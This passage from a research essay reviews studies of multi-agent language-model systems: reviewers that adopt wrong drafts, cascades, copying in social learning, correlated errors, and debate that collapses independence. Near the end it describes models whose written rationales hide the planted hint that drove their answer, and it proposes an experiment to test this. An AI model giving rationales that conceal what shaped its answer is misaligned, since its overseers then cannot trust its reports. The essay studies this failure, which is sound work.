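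*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler arrangement in which one agent drafts an answer and a second reviews it. The reviewer has its own evidence, such as the passages that contain the answer. Across five reviewing models and five sets of tasks, reviewers solved 2,667 items on their own but got 297 of these (11%) wrong after seeing the draft. The rate reached 32% in the worst combination of model and task set. In 77 of the 82 cases that the researchers checked in detail, the reviewer had adopted the draft's wrong answer.

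These reviewers could not ignore wrong drafts, although an extra message should not hurt a careful reader. When reviewers had their own evidence, the effects of right and wrong drafts almost cancelled out, for an average effect of −0.6 percentage points that could easily be zero. Having reviewers answer before seeing the draft didn't help, nor did instructing them to put their evidence first. In 60 rationales that the researchers read, the reviewers typically cited the right evidence and then followed the wrong answer.

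This looks a lot like model persuasion, but the reviewer may trust the draft's answer without finding its interpretation convincing. Gong and colleagues tested this by changing only the final answer and one sentence that stated it. The change had a clear effect in four of nine combinations of model and task, so part of the influence came from the conclusion itself rather than from the argument, which a listener who followed the fit rule would have looked at.

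Reasoning can also help a reviewer when its conclusion is wrong. In one set of questions, the model Kimi K2.6 wrote 87 wrong drafts. These lowered the reviewer's accuracy by about 23 points on the 18 questions it could solve alone and raised it by 19 points on the other 69. When a wrong draft helped, the reviewer had usually found the right answer somewhere in Kimi's reasoning, which it could not have done if it had seen only Kimi's final answer.

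The order of speaking matters too. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 study of groups with one misinformed member, the others adopted that member's answer in 0% to 17% of cases when the misinformed member spoke first and in 24% to 62% when it spoke last. The fit rule also favours the last speaker, but a tendency to give more weight to recent text would have the same effect.

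### Private evidence against the crowd

*Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) tests language models in a cascade setting, which none of these debates has. The agents decide one after another whether to buy a new car, and each sees the earlier decisions and receives a private message of known accuracy. Compared with Bayes' rule, the agents changed their beliefs too little when the message agreed with what they already thought and too much when it did not. They therefore needed a stronger public belief than a Bayesian would before they would ignore their own message and join a cascade.

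This bias could help the group. In the restaurant queue, copying starts at a lead of two choices, when the public odds are 49:9. If agents treated a contrary signal as 85% accurate instead of 70%, its odds of 17:3 would just outweigh 49:9. They would then follow the signal, and copying would start only at a lead of three. If everyone understood this, the herd would be right about 92.7% of the time (343/370) instead of 84.5%. As with mild condescension, the group would gain because choices would keep revealing private evidence for longer.

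The car buyers trusted their own evidence too much, while Gong and colleagues' reviewers gave theirs up. One possible explanation is that models overreact to whatever contradicts their current view, which was the private message for the buyers and the draft for the reviewers. Batra and colleagues found that labels also matter. Presenting another agent's text as the reader's own earlier response made the reader's odds of favouring it 2 to 4 times higher.

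Arghal and colleagues' experiment tests cascade theory's assumption about how people update their beliefs. It provides no evidence about stories, because the agents passed on only their decisions.

Another central idea of the theory is that each person who copies deprives the group of a discovery. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, gave ten agents a choice of 25 options with unknown average rewards, like a row of slot machines, for 100 rounds. Some agents could see what another had chosen and earned. A simple algorithm that kept track of each option and each neighbour earned clearly more when it could watch others. Two of the three language models earned about the same in total when they could watch others as when they could not, and the third, GPT-OSS, earned about a fifth less. All three earned 30% to 52% less per token, although only GPT-OSS's drop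 was too large to put down to chance.

GPT-OSS agents usually copied an option better than any they had found themselves, but the group then tried far fewer options. Some agents running another model used so many tokens deciding whom to watch that they ran out before choosing. Forcing agents to explore fixed the first problem and reserving tokens for the choice fixed the second, but neither gave agents a reliable advantage over working alone.

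Jha and colleagues then let groups of five agents write, revise and copy instructions for a task. Sharing instructions is closer to passing on know-how than to passing on a choice. Groups that shared did no better than agents that worked alone at the same cost. By the end of a typical GPT-OSS run, all five agents used instructions descended from a single early revision, whereas agents that could not copy had nearly five separate lines of instructions. This closely matches Banerjee's herd externality, except that the agents formed no false beliefs about one another.

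*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) uses the language of cascades to describe how simulated agents share political posts. Each agent decides whether to share a post after seeing how many of its contacts have shared it. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared the post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The agents have no private evidence, and sharing is neither right nor wrong, so the experiment shows how behaviour spreads and not how groups learn.

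### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Models make many of the same mistakes even if they never communicate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers on several large sets of questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer. This agreement was higher among more accurate models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

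*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which makes a majority vote less reliable. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer.

A made-up example shows how much weaker such agreement is as evidence. Two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, both are right 64% of the time and both give the same wrong answer 1.3% of the time, so an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. Suppose instead that when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and that when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Both are then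 right 70% of the time and give the same wrong answer 8.7% of the time, so an answer they agree on is right only 89% of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures the problem as the share of cases with at least one wrong answer in which both models give the same wrong answer. That share rises from 4% to 29% in this example.

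Confidence may not reveal the shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were confident in the wrong answers they shared, although the sample was too small to show that they shared more wrong answers than expected by chance.

Models are trained on much of the same text, so they probably pick up the same misconceptions. This could make rationales especially poor evidence among similar models. If one model gets a question wrong because it accepted a fallacious argument, a second model with similar training is more likely than an unrelated reader to accept that argument too, and so less likely to catch the mistake. The studies of correlated errors support the idea of shared misconceptions, since they show models making the same mistakes when working alone. They do not test whether those models also find the same wrong arguments persuasive.

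Debate adds copying to whatever errors the agents already share. Batra and colleagues convert the correlation ρ between three agents' successes and failures into a number of independent voters:

effective voters = 3/(1 + 2ρ)

If the three agents always succeed or fail together, ρ is 1 and they count as one voter. On questions where the agents disagreed at first, they counted as 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reconsidering alone for as many rounds. A user who treats three agreeing debaters as three independent opinions is making the same mistake as the naive herder.

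Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Social Networks of LLM Agents* that when almost every agent pays attention mainly to the same dominant source, a group of any size can carry no more information than a handful of independent members. Spreading attention widely removes this limit, most completely when every agent hears from the same number of others. They reproduced this change in modified versions of three standard tests.

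Agents' statements of agreement are an even weaker guide. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had newer models discuss 50 questions of political and social opinion. The models reported strong agreement in at least 71% of replies when told to be friendly and in at most 19% when told to be hostile. Yet more than 90% of their final choices matched their first ones, whatever the mix of models. Qian suggests that agents with the same information have little to teach one another, and that designers should give them different information instead of different conversational styles.

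### The missing comparison

Irrelevant text, deference to a majority, the order of speaking and honest mistakes could all lower accuracy after debate, so a fall alone does not show that unfaithful rationales caused it. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) notes that earlier studies of faithfulness looked at single agents, while critiques of debate did not measure faithfulness. None of the experiments above varies faithfulness while keeping the answer and the argument the same. Gong and colleagues' edited drafts come close, but a conclusion that contradicts its argument is a different fault from an argument that does not show where the conclusion came from.

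A direct test could start with planted hints that are right half the time. The researchers keep the cases in which a model follows the hint and writes a rationale that does not mention it. Other agents, each with some private evidence, then receive one of four messages:

- the answer alone
- the answer and the model's stated confidence
- the answer and the rationale as written
- the same rationale with an added sentence that discloses the hint

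The last two messages contain the same argument, so any difference in their effects would come from what readers know about where it came from. Comparing the unedited rationale with the answer alone would show whether the rationale leaves readers worse informed. The agents should also choose in turn, because a misleading story can do most of its harm to people who never hear it. Researchers would need to change one thing at a time, as *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) did when it let agents in logic puzzles see one another's confidence.
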